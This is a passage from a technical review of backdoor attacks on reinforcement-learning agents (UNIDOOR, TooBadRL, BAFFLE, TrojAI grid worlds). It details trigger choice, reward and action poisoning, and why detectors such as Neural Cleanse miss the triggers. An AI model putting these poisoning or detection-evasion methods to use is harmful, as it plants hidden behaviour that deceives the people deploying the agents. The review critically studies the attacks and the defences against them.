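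This could have happened because the test included many states after touchdown, where the trigger does change something, or because the policy learned to fire that engine often during ordinary flight and correct for it with the other engines. Firing a side engine often would lower the score only slightly, since the older Gym code for *lunar lander* deducts 0.03 points per frame for it and awards 100 points for a safe landing. But if the policy did learn this, it would have a slightly odd way of flying and no hidden behaviour.

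A less extreme version of this problem affects other designs. A CartPole policy keeps the pole balanced by pushing the cart towards the side the pole is falling to. Two of the CartPole triggers indicate a pole that leans or falls to the left, and the target action is a push to the left. In MountainCar, a car that is already moving right at high speed should normally accelerate right, which is also the target action. A clean policy might therefore score well on these designs. Ma and colleagues' main results don't include a clean policy's responses to the same triggers, so they don't show how much of the success is due to the backdoor.

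### Success, clean return and the size of the reward

Ma and colleagues compared several rules for rewarding the target action while keeping the triggers the same. The table shows two of these rules, the fixed +1 and −1 from TrojDRL and UNIDOOR's own rule, which adjusts the reward during training. Each figure is an average over a task's single-backdoor designs and three random seeds. Predator-prey and WorldCom are games with several agents, trained here with the DDPG algorithm.

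| Task | Fixed reward: attack success | Fixed reward: clean return | Adjusted reward: attack success | Adjusted reward: clean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 98.0% | 0.991 | 98.1% | 0.999 |
| Acrobot | 54.7% | 1.000 | 88.5% | 0.993 |
| Lunar Lander | 41.0% | 0.992 | 91.3% | 0.960 |
| MountainCar | 81.0% | 0.826 | 72.6% | 0.990 |
| Pendulum | 64.7% | 1.000 | 82.1% | 1.000 |
| Bipedal Walker | 88.3% | 0.972 | 89.1% | 0.880 |
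| Predator-prey | 2.8% | 1.000 | 78.2% | 0.939 |
| WorldCom | 2.9% | 0.971 | 97.6% | 0.926 |
| Hopper | 99.5% | 0.442 | 84.6% | 0.819 |
| Reacher | 99.5% | 0.950 | 98.5% | 0.991 |
| Half Cheetah | 95.2% | 0.658 | 97.0% | 0.844 |

The fixed reward can be too small or too large for the task. In Lunar Lander, the agent loses 100 points for a crash and gains 10 for each leg on the ground, so a bonus of 1 hardly matters. If the target action makes a crash more likely, the agent does better by ignoring the bonus. In Half Cheetah, the training code rescales the ordinary rewards, and a bonus of 1 seems to be large by comparison. The agent learns the backdoor but runs badly without the trigger. A rule that adds 10 for the target action makes this worse, with a clean return of 0.311. In CartPole, where the agent earns 1 point per step, the fixed reward happens to be about the right size.

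Ma and colleagues also varied the size of the fixed reward across 38 designs in the six Gym tasks. No single value worked for all of them. *SleeperNets* explains more generally that a fixed reward cannot adapt to the state, the task or the learning algorithm. Even within one task, the target action may be harmless in one state and disastrous in another, so the reward needed to make it attractive also differs.

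UNIDOOR begins poisoning only after the agent has started to learn its ordinary task. It raises the backdoor reward while the agent is learning the target action too slowly, and lowers it if the clean return falls. When Ma and colleagues removed this adjustment, average attack success dropped from 85.5% to 40.2% in the Gym tasks and from 88.8% to 1.1% in the PyBullet tasks.

The averages make it hard to compare individual triggers. Each of the four CartPole designs must have succeeded more than 92% of the time, since the average would otherwise be lower. But MountainCar's 72.6% average covers one trigger at an ordinary position and one at an unreachable velocity, and either could account for most of the failures. The study therefore doesn't show whether impossible values are easier to learn than ordinary ones, even though it tested both.

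An average can also hide runs that failed completely. Ma and colleagues added single backdoors to Bipedal Walker policies that had already finished training, and report a clean return of 1.000 and an attack success rate of 0.333. The harmonic mean of the two, which they calculated before averaging, is also 0.333. These numbers are consistent only if the backdoor worked perfectly in a third of the cases and not at all in the rest, so the attack success rate here measures how often backdoor training converged.

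### Target actions that the agent rarely tries

An agent can learn that an action earns a reward only by trying it. In CartPole, an agent that explores at random makes the target push half the time. With continuous actions, random exploration matches the target much less often. Pendulum's torque ranges from −2 to 2, according to the Farama Foundation. If the target is the maximum torque and the agent picks torques evenly at random, it has a 1 in 80 chance of coming within UNIDOOR's tolerance of 0.05.

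A random action is less likely to match the target with each additional motor. In the PyBullet tasks, the target is a torque of 1, or of −1, on every motor at once, and the same tolerance covers all the motors together. If torques are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, a match happens about once in 2,000 tries with Reacher's two motors, once in 120,000 with Hopper's three and once in 50 billion with Half Cheetah's six. In a triggered state, every action that misses the target receives the same penalty, so the penalty doesn't show the agent which actions are closer to the target.

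UNIDOOR gets around this with action tampering, which replaces the action the agent took with the target action in some of the poisoned training records. It leaves the agent's own action in the others, so that the policy is also trained on the outcomes of other actions. Without action tampering, average success fell from 88.8% to 42.1% in the PyBullet tasks and from 53.3% to 9.5% in the multi-agent games. In the Gym tasks, most of which have discrete actions, it fell only from 85.5% to 84.3%.

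The 42.1% is far higher than the odds above suggest. A real policy samples torques around its current mean rather than evenly across the range, and the simulator may clip torques to the limit, which makes maximum torques fairly common. A target in the middle of the range could be harder to find by chance, but none of the PyBullet designs uses one.

### What the state plots show

Ma and colleagues' plots of visited states cover only episodes without a trigger, and they are nearly identical for clean and backdoored policies. If a backdoored policy visits the same states as a clean one, a defender who has only the suspect policy can run it without triggers and use the recorded states to set the limits for a range test. A cart position of −4.8 would lie far outside the recorded states.

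### Velocities at their median in MuJoCo

*BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses trigger values from the middle of the normal range. It studies offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed file of recorded states, actions and rewards without interacting with the environment, so the attacker only needs to publish a poisoned file. In Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D, three simulated MuJoCo robots, the trigger sets three velocity readings from one part of the body to their medians in the clean data.

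Gong and colleagues changed 10% of the records. In each one they inserted the trigger, replaced the action with a bad one and set the reward higher than 75% of the rewards in the clean data. To find the bad actions, they trained a second agent on the same data to earn as little reward as possible. They wrote these actions directly into the dataset, so the attack didn't depend on how often an agent would have tried them.

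They then trained agents with nine algorithms. The table shows average losses. In both triggered tests, the trigger was present for 20 of the 1,000 steps in an episode, either all in a row or one step at a time.

| Task | Clean return lost to poisoning | Return lost, 20 triggered steps in a row | Return lost, one triggered step in every 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 9.6% | 63.2% | 28.3% |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.3% | 53.9% | 12.9% |
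| Walker2D | 3.0% | 64.7% | 14.9% |

A run of bad actions probably makes a robot fall, while a single bad action leaves it time to recover. The averages combine very different results. In Hopper, the loss from showing the trigger for 20 steps in a row ranged from 0.4% to 86.4%, and the agent with the lowest loss had hardly learned to hop. Gong and colleagues also showed the trigger to clean agents, which Ma and colleagues did not. Averaged over the three robots and a driving task, clean agents lost 3.3% of their return when the trigger appeared every 20 steps, compared with 27.4% for the poisoned agents, so the backdoor caused most of the damage, not the lost velocity readings.

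A median is by definition inside the normal range, so a range test on each entry will never reject this trigger, and a z-score test is very unlikely to. A monitor could still compare successive steps and look for contradictions, such as a joint's velocity reading staying at the median while its angle changes at a different rate.

The poisoned file should be easier to detect than a robot whose trigger is active. About 200,000 of the 2 million records in Hopper's file contain exactly the same three velocities. Continuous measurements almost never repeat like that, so a simple count of repeated values would expose the poisoning. Gong and colleagues did not try this. They tested activation clustering and spectral signatures, whose average F1 scores on the robot tasks were only between 0.06 and 0.22, where 1 means perfect detection. Neural Cleanse identified a trigger in only one of the 27 robot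 agents.

The driving task allows a rough comparison with a patch, because its agents saw camera images and the trigger was a white 4 × 4 square in the corner. The triggered agents lost 47.4% of their return, a smaller loss than in any of the robot tasks. Activation clustering and spectral signatures detected the poisoned data somewhat better than in the robot tasks, with an average F1 score of 0.34. Gong and colleagues suggest that the patch is harder to learn because it covers less than 1% of the image, whereas three velocities make up 27% of Hopper's observation. That may be right, but the driving file was also at least ten times smaller than the robot files, and several of the driving agents performed badly even without a trigger.

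### Joint angles that the robot reaches by itself

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, poisoned only the rewards. Because their attacker does not edit states during training, the trigger must be a state that the agent sometimes reaches on its own. They chose states that a normally trained policy rarely visits. After training, the attacker activates the backdoor by changing the position or angle in the observation.

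The method learns small changes to the rewards across many states, so that the target action appears better than the alternatives by a chosen margin whenever the trigger is present. The table shows returns averaged over five runs, using the margin that worked well in each task.

| Task | Trigger | Clean policy: no trigger | Clean policy: trigger | Backdoored policy: no trigger | Backdoored policy: trigger |
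|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Cart more than 0.5 to the right | 471 | 464 | 468 | 136 |
| Hopper | Head angle between 3° and 4° | 3,486 | 3,449 | 3,410 | 610 |
| Walker2D | Head leaning back more than 34° | 3,541 | 3,350 | 3,378 | 962 |

These results depend heavily on the margin. The best margin was 4 for CartPole, 0.5 for Hopper and 0.25 for Walker2D. With a margin of 0.25, the triggered CartPole policy still scored 362. In Hopper, the clean return fell by about a fifth at both the smallest and the largest margins tested. An attacker would have to try several margins for each task, much as with the fixed rewards in UNIDOOR.

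Zhang and colleagues argue that rare states make the backdoor stealthier. A rare trigger does help preserve the clean return, because the agent seldom runs into it by accident, but it is also easier to notice for someone monitoring the observations. Walker2D's backward lean of 34° could well fall outside the range seen in a good policy's episodes. CartPole's trigger is ordinary in the middle of an episode, but Zhang and colleagues apply it at the first step, when the cart is normally within 0.05 of the centre. Hopper's trigger is the hardest to detect with a range test, since a robot that leans a degree or two more or less will pass through the same angles.

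## Choosing which coordinate to change and by how much

Ma and colleagues chose their state entries and values by hand, and their averages over several designs don't show how much any single choice mattered. Li and colleagues trained policies with different entries and values as the trigger and found that attack success and clean return both varied widely, and that some combinations failed completely. Their attack, TooBadRL, therefore follows a fixed procedure. It waits until the agent has learned its normal task, ranks the state entries by their influence on the policy, and searches for a value for the top-ranked entry.

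They tested it on the six Gym tasks and three PyBullet robots from the UNIDOOR study. They used PPO and two related algorithms, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C). Most of their results are combined scores, the harmonic mean of the clean return C and the attack success rate A:

combined score = 2CA / (C + A)

Both quantities run from 0 to 1, and the score is high only if both are high. A low score doesn't show which of them is low. For example, 0.41 could mean a perfect clean return with 26% attack success, or perfect attack success with a clean return of 0.26.

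### Waiting until the agent can do its task

When Li and colleagues poisoned Hopper's training from the start, attack success rose quickly but the clean return stayed near zero throughout. The backdoor is a much easier task than hopping, so it probably dominated the policy before the agent had learned to hop. They also delayed the poisoning by fixed shares of the training time in four tasks. Attack success and clean return both came close to their best values in most of these tasks once the delay exceeded 40% to 50% of training.

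TooBadRL uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares pairs of numbers without assuming that they follow a bell curve, to choose when to start poisoning. The test pairs the agent's latest evaluation scores with the scores just before them, and poisoning begins if the latest scores are not significantly better.

This is a weak test for a plateau. With five scores in each group, as in the paper's example, the result is significant at the 5% level only if all five latest scores are higher than their counterparts. One unlucky evaluation can end the wait while the agent is still improving. The wait can also end before the agent has made any progress, because the test finds no improvement then either. The exact threshold seems to matter little, since raising it from 5% to as much as 10% never lowered the combined score by more than 0.044.

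UNIDOOR waits much less time, either ten episodes or until the clean score reaches 0.05. When Ma and colleagues removed this wait, the combined score barely changed in the Gym tasks (from 0.895 to 0.894) and rose from 0.872 to 0.918 in the PyBullet tasks, which include Hopper. It fell sharply only in the multi-agent games, from 0.589 to 0.221. Early poisoning is therefore not always harmful. The size of the backdoor reward may explain the difference between the two methods. UNIDOOR lowers this reward when the clean return falls, while TooBadRL gives a large one, such as the highest reward the agent earned during the wait.

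### Ranking the entries by their Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players according to what each one adds. Here the players are the entries of the state and the winnings are the policy's output. To leave an entry out, the method replaces its real value with its average. If F is the set of all entries and f(S) is the policy's output when only the entries in S have their real values, the Shapley value of entry j is

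φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain j. In words, φⱼ is the average change in the output when entry j joins, over all the orders in which the entries could join.

Suppose a CartPole policy saw only the pole's angle and angular velocity, and that in one particular state it gave these probabilities of pushing right:

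| Entries with their real values | Probability of pushing right |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| Angle only | 0.7 |
| Angular velocity only | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Adding the angle raises the probability by 0.2 if it is added first and by 0.3 if it is added after the angular velocity, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. Adding the angular velocity raises it by 0.1 if added first and by 0.2 if added second, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The two values sum to the total rise of 0.4.

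If the pole leaned the other way, the same entries would lower the probability and their Shapley values would be negative. Li and colleagues therefore average the absolute values over many states. An exact calculation requires the policy's output for every set of entries. Two entries form only four sets, but the 24 entries of Bipedal Walker form about 16.8 million, so the method estimates the Shapley values from a sample of 100 to 10,000 sets per state.

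In all four tasks where Li and colleagues tried each entry in turn, entries with higher Shapley values tended to give higher combined scores. An entry picked at random could score below 0.2, particularly in Bipedal Walker and Hopper.

A Shapley value measures how much an entry's normal variation affects a clean policy. An entry that hardly varies will rank low even if the network would react strongly to an unusual reading. A trigger also doesn't have to start out influential, since SpecDRL succeeds in Atari with one that has little influence at first.

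Changing more state entries did not improve the combined score. The table compares a trigger that changes the top-ranked entry with one that overwrites the entire state, for policies trained with PPO.

| Task | One entry: attack success | One entry: clean return | All entries: attack success | All entries: clean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.9% | 1.000 | 99.3% | 1.000 |
| Bipedal Walker | 98.1% | 0.979 | 99.7% | 0.929 |
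| Pendulum | 94.4% | 1.000 | 94.9% | 0.974 |
| Hopper | 96.7% | 1.000 | 98.2% | 0.958 |

Overwriting every entry raised attack success slightly in three of the four tasks but lowered the clean return by more. High success is unsurprising here, because all triggered observations are identical and the policy has to learn only one action for one input. This trigger would also be very easy to detect, since a moving robot almost never sends the same full set of readings twice in a row. A single frozen entry is less conspicuous, although a monitor that looks for stuck sensors would find it too if the attacker held the trigger for several steps.

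### Searching for a value

TooBadRL starts by setting the chosen entry to the middle of its allowed range in a typical state, such as the average of many clean states. It then moves the value, within that range, in whichever direction makes the policy more likely to take the target action. If actions are continuous, it instead moves the value to bring the policy's average action closer to the target.

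The policy has no backdoor yet, so the search looks for a reading that already pushes a normal policy toward the target action. As with some of UNIDOOR's CartPole triggers, a clean policy might already take that action. Li and colleagues don't report how clean policies respond to the optimised triggers, so some of the measured success may not come from the backdoor. Gong and colleagues did test clean agents with their median velocities and found that the agents lost little.

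The search also requires more access than Li and colleagues assume the attacker has. They assume that the attacker doesn't know the network's structure or the final weights of a normal agent, but the attacker needs the policy's weights at the end of the wait to calculate which way to move the value.

To find out how much the search contributes, they kept the chosen entry and set it to simpler values. The table shows the combined scores under PPO, averaged over five random seeds.

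| Value | Acrobot | Bipedal Walker | Pendulum | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.971 | 0.983 |
| Midpoint | 0.879 | 0.708 | 0.904 | 0.733 |
| Median | 0.893 | 0.738 | 0.892 | 0.703 |
| Mean | 0.852 | 0.691 | 0.828 | 0.509 |
| Maximum | 0.687 | 0.527 | 0.692 | 0.410 |
| Minimum | 0.679 | 0.514 | 0.704 | 0.427 |
| Random | 0.294 | 0.199 | 0.258 | 0.162 |

The random scores are surprisingly low. In Pendulum, the cosine and sine of the angle cover their entire range in clean episodes, so a random value for either would lie between the minimum and maximum. Yet the random trigger scored far worse than either extreme or any of the values near the middle. The same would be true of the cosines and sines in Acrobot. Drawing a new random value each time the trigger was inserted could explain the low scores, because the policy would have had no fixed value to learn. Li and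 colleagues don't say whether they did this.

Repeating the search up to 100 times during the rest of training made almost no difference. This makes sense because once the policy has started to learn the backdoor, the current trigger value is already a good choice.

Random noise of up to 0.01, added to the value at each step of the search, reduced Hopper's combined score from 0.983 to 0.967, and noise of up to 0.05 reduced it to 0.830. With noise of up to 0.1, the scores in several tasks were close to 0.2 or lower. The noise may have led the search to a value much further from the best one, because it is otherwise hard to see why a value about 0.1 away would do so much worse than the maximum or the median.

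The noise in these experiments changed which trigger value the policy trained on. Li and colleagues did not vary the trigger shown to the trained policy, which is when a real sensor would add noise. So the results do not directly test their claim that the attack tolerates inaccurate sensors.

### Whether abnormal values are easier to learn

In all four tasks, trigger values at the maximum or minimum scored lower than those at the mean, median or midpoint. This appears to contradict the plausible assumption that the most abnormal value is the easiest trigger to learn because the network is least likely to confuse it with anything else.

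However, the maximum here is the largest value that Li and colleagues observed in clean states after the wait, so a trained agent does sometimes produce it. The experiment did not test impossible values, such as the velocity of 100 set by the CartPole trigger.

We also can't tell from the combined score whether the policies failed to learn the extreme triggers or learned them at the expense of the normal task. Elsewhere in the study, a version of TrojDRL with a fixed value and no search reached 98.7% success on Hopper under PPO, slightly more than TooBadRL's 98.3%, but its clean return was 0.606, compared with 0.941 for TooBadRL. Ma and colleagues saw the same pattern on Hopper when they combined TrojDRL's fixed reward with hand-picked values of 5 and −5. The extreme values may have scored poorly because of a similar drop in clean return.

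An extreme but possible value might cause this damage because it already requires a particular action. A robot leaning as far as it ever does needs a specific correction, and a backdoor that requires a different action forces the network to treat very similar observations differently. An impossible value avoids this conflict because no clean observation is near it, and an optimised value avoids it because the clean policy already tends toward the target action there. If this is right, a trigger is easier to learn when it conflicts less with normal behaviour, and an abnormal value helps only when it reduces that conflict.

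The median doesn't fit this explanation very well. Clean observations are common around it and call for many different actions, so it should conflict with normal behaviour at least as much as an extreme value does, yet it did better. Reporting attack success and clean return separately, and testing a few impossible values, would help to settle the question.

The experiment does not show whether optimised triggers are hard to detect. Li and colleagues argue that keeping the value within the allowed range avoids out-of-distribution triggers, but this holds only if the range comes from clean episodes, since declared ranges can include values that never occur in an actual episode. The results list the scores of the optimised triggers but not their values, so we cannot tell whether a range test would reject them. Even a normal value can be inconsistent with the other entries or the previous step,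 and the search does not prevent this.

### Results that don't agree with each other

The four tasks in the ablations also appear in the main comparison, where Li and colleagues averaged over ten seeds instead of five. The same attack with the same algorithm scored lower there every time:

| Task (PPO) | Combined score in the main comparison | Combined score in the ablations |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.946 | 0.999 |
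| Bipedal Walker | 0.917 | 0.980 |
| Pendulum | 0.914 | 0.971 |
| Hopper | 0.970 | 0.983 |

The choice of seeds could account for some of this, but all four differences go the same way, which is suspicious. The introduction also presents the higher numbers as attack success rates, although they are combined scores. The lower numbers are the right ones to compare with other attacks. On Acrobot under PPO, they put TooBadRL slightly behind BadRL, the attack by Cui and colleagues, which scored 0.956.

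TooBadRL's reported average success rate for Half-Cheetah, 0.829, is wrong. The rates for the three algorithms are 0.894, 0.764 and 0.538, which average 0.732. With the correct figure, TooBadRL no longer has the highest average success rate on this task, because TrojDRL averaged 0.752.

Some combined scores are also higher than the results next to them allow. An average of harmonic means cannot exceed the harmonic mean of the averages. For Hopper under PPO, a clean return of 0.941 and a success rate of 0.983 limit the combined score to 0.961, but the reported score is 0.970.

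These errors are small compared with the gap between an optimised value and a random one. But they matter for the claim that TooBadRL has the best combined score in all nine tasks, because its lead over the next attack is only 0.002 in Pendulum, 0.003 in Lunar Lander and 0.005 in Half-Cheetah.

TooBadRL's success rate on Hopper also varied widely with the choice of algorithm, from 98.3% with PPO to 78.3% with TRPO and 59.3% with A2C. A success rate measured with one algorithm is therefore weak evidence of how easily another would learn the same kind of trigger.

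### The baseline described as in-distribution

One attack in the comparison supposedly uses in-distribution triggers, following Ashcraft and Karra. It did well on CartPole but failed almost completely on several robots. Li and colleagues describe this baseline in one sentence, as an attack whose triggers look like natural patterns. They don't say which patterns they used or how they changed the rewards.

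UNIDOOR includes a baseline based on the same work and describes it more clearly. To compare reward rules fairly, Ma and colleagues kept only the reward rule from that work and combined it with their own fixed-value triggers. The rule makes a negative reward positive if the agent takes the target action and otherwise leaves the reward unchanged. The table shows attack success under PPO in both studies.

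| Task | Baseline in TooBadRL | Baseline in UNIDOOR |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 95.7% | 82.1% |
| Acrobot | 49.9% | 53.5% |
| MountainCar | 55.4% | 81.0% |
| Lunar Lander | 80.7% | 47.6% |
| Pendulum | 70.4% | 47.5% |
| Bipedal Walker | 0.03% | 26.8% |
| Hopper | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| Reacher | 19.4% | 18.4% |
| Half-Cheetah | 1.3% | 0.0% |

In UNIDOOR, the baseline probably failed on the robots because of its reward rule. A robot that moves well earns mostly positive rewards, and the rule leaves those unchanged, so the agent gains little or nothing by taking the target action. The triggers cannot be the reason, because the same triggers worked on Hopper and Half-Cheetah with UNIDOOR's own reward rule. They weren't in-distribution either, since the CartPole designs include the velocity of 100.

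The rule has no effect in CartPole, where every reward is +1. The 82.1% success rate must therefore come largely from how the policy happens to respond to those extreme values, without any reward for the backdoor. This result is the closest either study comes to testing a clean policy, and it suggests that high success rates on CartPole are weak evidence of a backdoor. The accidental success is also unreliable, since the same rule gave only 35.3% in the CartPole designs with several backdoors.

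MountainCar provides a check on this reading. The agent there gets −1 at every step, so making the reward positive for the target action produces the same +1 and −1 rewards that TrojDRL uses. Ma and colleagues report identical results for the two rules.

The baseline in TooBadRL fails on the same three PyBullet robots, and its results on Reacher and Hopper are close to UNIDOOR's. This suggests that TooBadRL adapted the method similarly, although the numbers for some other tasks differ considerably. If it did, the comparison is unfair to in-distribution triggers, because it mainly tests a reward rule that cannot work in many of these tasks and leaves out most of the original method, in which Ashcraft and Karra trained the backdoor as a second task with its own rewards. Zhang and colleagues got a Hopper policy to respond to an ordinary head angle, so a natural pattern can work as a trigger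 on at least one simulated robot.

### Neural Cleanse and the optimised triggers

Li and colleagues tested policies for Acrobot, Bipedal Walker, Pendulum and Hopper with Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from the network, and it found none of the triggers. They suggest that the triggers are too small and too similar to normal variation to detect, and that the policies' response to them depends on the rest of the state. The last suggestion is hard to reconcile with the 99.9% success rate on Acrobot, where the policy took the target action in practically every triggered state.

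Neural Cleanse may be poorly suited to control tasks. It looks for an action that an unusually small change to the input can bring about. In control tasks, small changes normally have large effects, since a slight change in a pole's angle can reverse the correct push, so a backdoor may not stand out. Acrobot also has only three actions to compare, and Bipedal Walker, Pendulum and Hopper have continuous actions, so the usual comparison between actions would have to be adapted.

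Neural Cleanse also missed nearly all of Gong and colleagues' robot triggers, which were not optimised. Li and colleagues did not test Neural Cleanse on their own maximum or median triggers, so there is no evidence that the optimisation made detection harder. A better test would be BIRD (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which also reconstructs triggers but was designed for reinforcement learning and needs only the trained policy and a clean environment. Li and colleagues cite BIRD but did not run it.

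Neural Cleanse also never examines the observations that reach a running agent, so its failure on Hopper doesn't show whether the optimised reading was outside the normal range, contradicted the other readings or stayed the same for too long. The study's other defence, subspace projection, does alter incoming observations, and it lowered the combined score by less than 6%. But Li and colleagues used it to remove the trigger and did not test whether it could detect the trigger.

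## Rare object patterns in grid worlds

Ashcraft and Karra introduced the in-distribution attack in 2021 with an agent that moves around a small grid, and TooBadRL and UNIDOOR later adapted it as a baseline. Grid worlds suit the study of natural triggers because they contain only discrete objects on discrete squares, so one can list the arrangements that the environment produces and estimate how often each occurs. This is much harder with camera images or joint angles.

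### A cross of lava

Ashcraft and Karra modified a navigation task from MiniGrid, a library of simple grid worlds. The agent has to cross a "river" of lava, a straight line of deadly squares with one gap, to reach a green goal square. They added a line of three lava squares, and the positions of the river, the gap and the extra line could all vary. The trigger was the cross or T that formed when the extra line met the river. An agent that saw this pattern earned a reward only if it stepped into one of the pattern's lava squares.

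This trigger is in-distribution because the environment produces the same crosses when the reward is normal. The altered reward applied in all ten parallel copies of the environment, whereas for Boxing only two of the ten copies were triggered. The agent could therefore learn to reach the goal only from episodes where the two lines didn't meet or where it didn't see them meet. After training, it reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the trigger and went to the lava pattern in 94 of 100 episodes in which it saw the trigger. These results come from a single agent, and with 100 episodes per test the true rates could be a few points higher or lower.

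### Shifted numbers in LavaWorld

The 2025 follow-up by Ashcraft and colleagues uses three grid worlds and a robot simulation. It was part of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that the team avoided TrojDRL's grey patch because it was too similar to the image backdoors they were already building.

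LavaWorld is the simplest of the four environments and the only one with an out-of-distribution trigger. The agent again has to cross a line of lava through a single gap. It sees the 7 × 7 squares in front of it, each described by three whole numbers, which makes 147 numbers in total. It can move forward, turn left or turn right. If it reaches the goal at step t of an episode that may last T steps, it earns

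R = 1 − 0.9 · t/T

and it earns nothing otherwise. The trigger either adds the same number, between 20 and 200, to all 147 entries or multiplies them all by a number between 10 and 24. The agent should then walk into any lava square.

Ashcraft and colleagues also take the values modulo 256 to keep them small, and they expect this to make the trigger harder to learn when the values are large. But according to Reese and colleagues, clean entries lie between 0 and 10, so the largest triggered values are 210 for addition and 240 for multiplication, and the modulo never changes them. This trigger therefore destroys no information, unlike the multiplication in Boxing.

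A range test catches it immediately, because addition raises every entry to at least 20 and multiplication raises every entry of 2 or more above the normal maximum of 10.

The published formula for the altered reward doesn't match Ashcraft and colleagues' description, in which lava earns a positive reward and the goal earns none. The formula replaces a positive reward R with 1 − R, so an agent would still earn nothing in the lava and would earn more the later it reached the goal. The code presumably follows the description, since the agents did learn to enter the lava.

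Reese and colleagues trained with the usual mix of eight clean copies and two poisoned ones. They report that other proportions also worked, but that the best proportion for each trigger tended to depend on the environment, the desired behaviour and the training method.

### A cross among scattered lava squares

Randomized LavaWorld replaces the river with ten lava squares placed at random in an 11 × 11 grid, always leaving a safe path to the goal. Almost any small group of lava squares can therefore occur by chance. The main trigger is a cross of five lava squares, made up of a centre square and its four neighbours, with the corners of the 3 × 3 block empty. A second trigger, the "arrow", uses only three lava squares, for example those above, left and right of an empty centre.

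The agent has to enter one of the lava squares in the pattern, and other lava doesn't count. According to Reese and colleagues, the altered reward lasts until the end of the episode, even if the cross goes out of view. The networks in this environment have no memory, so an agent that turns away from the cross can't detect that the reward has changed.

Training followed a curriculum that began with an easier task, a 7 × 7 grid with five lava squares and no trigger. Once the agent's average reward reached 0.8, it moved to eight clean and two poisoned copies of the full grid. In the poisoned copies, Ashcraft and colleagues placed the cross in or near the agent's field of view, because the agent could otherwise reach the goal without seeing the cross. They found that the curriculum made training more efficient but doubted that it was strictly necessary.

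The backdoored models selected for closer study reached the goal in 100% of clean episodes and succeeded in 93% of triggered ones. Clean models were also scored as successful in about a quarter of triggered episodes, probably because reaching the goal counts as correct if the agent never saw the cross. If the backdoored models missed the cross equally often, they responded correctly in about 91% of the episodes where they saw it.

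### Coloured walls and near misses

In Colorful Memory, the agent starts in a room with either a ball or a key. It walks down a corridor to a junction, with a ball on one side and a key on the other, and has to choose the object it saw at the start. It can't see the first object from the junction, so its network includes gated recurrent units, which carry information from one step to the next.

Each wall square has one of six colours, chosen at random for every episode. The trigger is a fixed sequence of colours on particular squares. The Room Trigger uses three squares in the starting room, and the End Trigger uses nine squares, seven on the far wall and two at the end of the corridor. For some models, both had to be present. When the trigger is present, the agent should choose the wrong object.

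The first backdoored agents often chose the wrong object when the trigger was absent, particularly when the wall colours resembled it. Ashcraft and colleagues therefore added "close-to-trigger" environments, where they put the trigger on the walls, changed a few of its squares to other colours and kept the ordinary reward. Of the ten parallel environments, four were ordinary, four were close-to-trigger and two were poisoned. Adding the close-to-trigger environments reduced false activations, presumably because an agent could no longer rely on recognising only part of the trigger.

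Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) had already reported this problem in *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*. They trained agents to cross grids with holes in them and found that a backdoored agent sometimes went to the attacker's location without the trigger, which they called an unintentional activation.

### How often training worked

The models described so far were selected because they succeeded. To compare the environments, Ashcraft and colleagues also counted how many models reached a 95% success rate across a much wider set of triggers, networks and training settings. In the robot simulation, Modified Safety Gymnasium, the trigger is a group of obstacles in set positions around a wheeled robot.

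| Environment | Clean models, clean task | Backdoored models, triggered task | Backdoored models, clean task | First two columns combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 415 of 450 (92.2%) | 242 of 450 (53.8%) | 419 of 450 (93.1%) | 657 of 900 (73.0%) |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 496 of 496 (100.0%) | 99 of 741 (13.4%) | 622 of 741 (83.9%) | 595 of 1,237 (48.1%) |
| Colorful Memory | 90 of 180 (50.0%) | 242 of 360 (67.2%) | 310 of 360 (86.1%) | 332 of 540 (61.5%) |
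| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 240 of 240 (100.0%) | 239 of 240 (99.6%) | 240 of 240 (100.0%) | 479 of 480 (99.8%) |

An attacker needs a model that does both tasks well, but the table gives separate counts for each task, so the number of models that do both can only be bounded. In LavaWorld, between 211 and 242 of the 450 backdoored models must have reached 95% on both tasks. In Randomized LavaWorld, at most 99 of 741 did.

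Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that backdoors did not generally harm performance on the clean task. An exception was Randomized LavaWorld, where every clean model learned the task but 16% of the backdoored models did not. In Colorful Memory, backdoored models did far better on the clean task than clean models did. The researchers suggest that the extra training needed for the backdoor may have helped, but say the reason is unclear.

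### Whether natural triggers are harder to learn

Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that in-distribution triggers can be harder for a model to learn and describe out-of-distribution triggers as easy. Their table gives this little support. Of the three environments with natural triggers, Colorful Memory and Safety Gymnasium did better than LavaWorld, whose trigger is unnatural, and only Randomized LavaWorld did worse.

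Whether the overall success rate with natural triggers is higher or lower than LavaWorld's 53.8% depends on how the runs are averaged. It is 43% if all the runs are pooled and 60% if the three environments count equally. The pooled rate is lower because more than half of the runs with natural triggers took place in Randomized LavaWorld.

The environments also differ in almost everything else that could affect learning. These are the settings that Ashcraft and colleagues list as successful:

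| Environment | Algorithm | Network | Maximum frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | PPO | Small, no memory | 5 million |
| Randomized LavaWorld | PPO, different software library | Small, no memory | 50 million |
| Colorful Memory | PPO | Recurrent | 4 billion |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | OPAC² | Fully connected, no memory | 10 million |

OPAC² is the Johns Hopkins team's own algorithm. Colorful Memory's limit is 800 times LavaWorld's, so some LavaWorld runs may have run out of time. The Safety Gymnasium robot gets reward feedback at every step as it approaches its target, while the grid-world agents get it only at the end of an episode.

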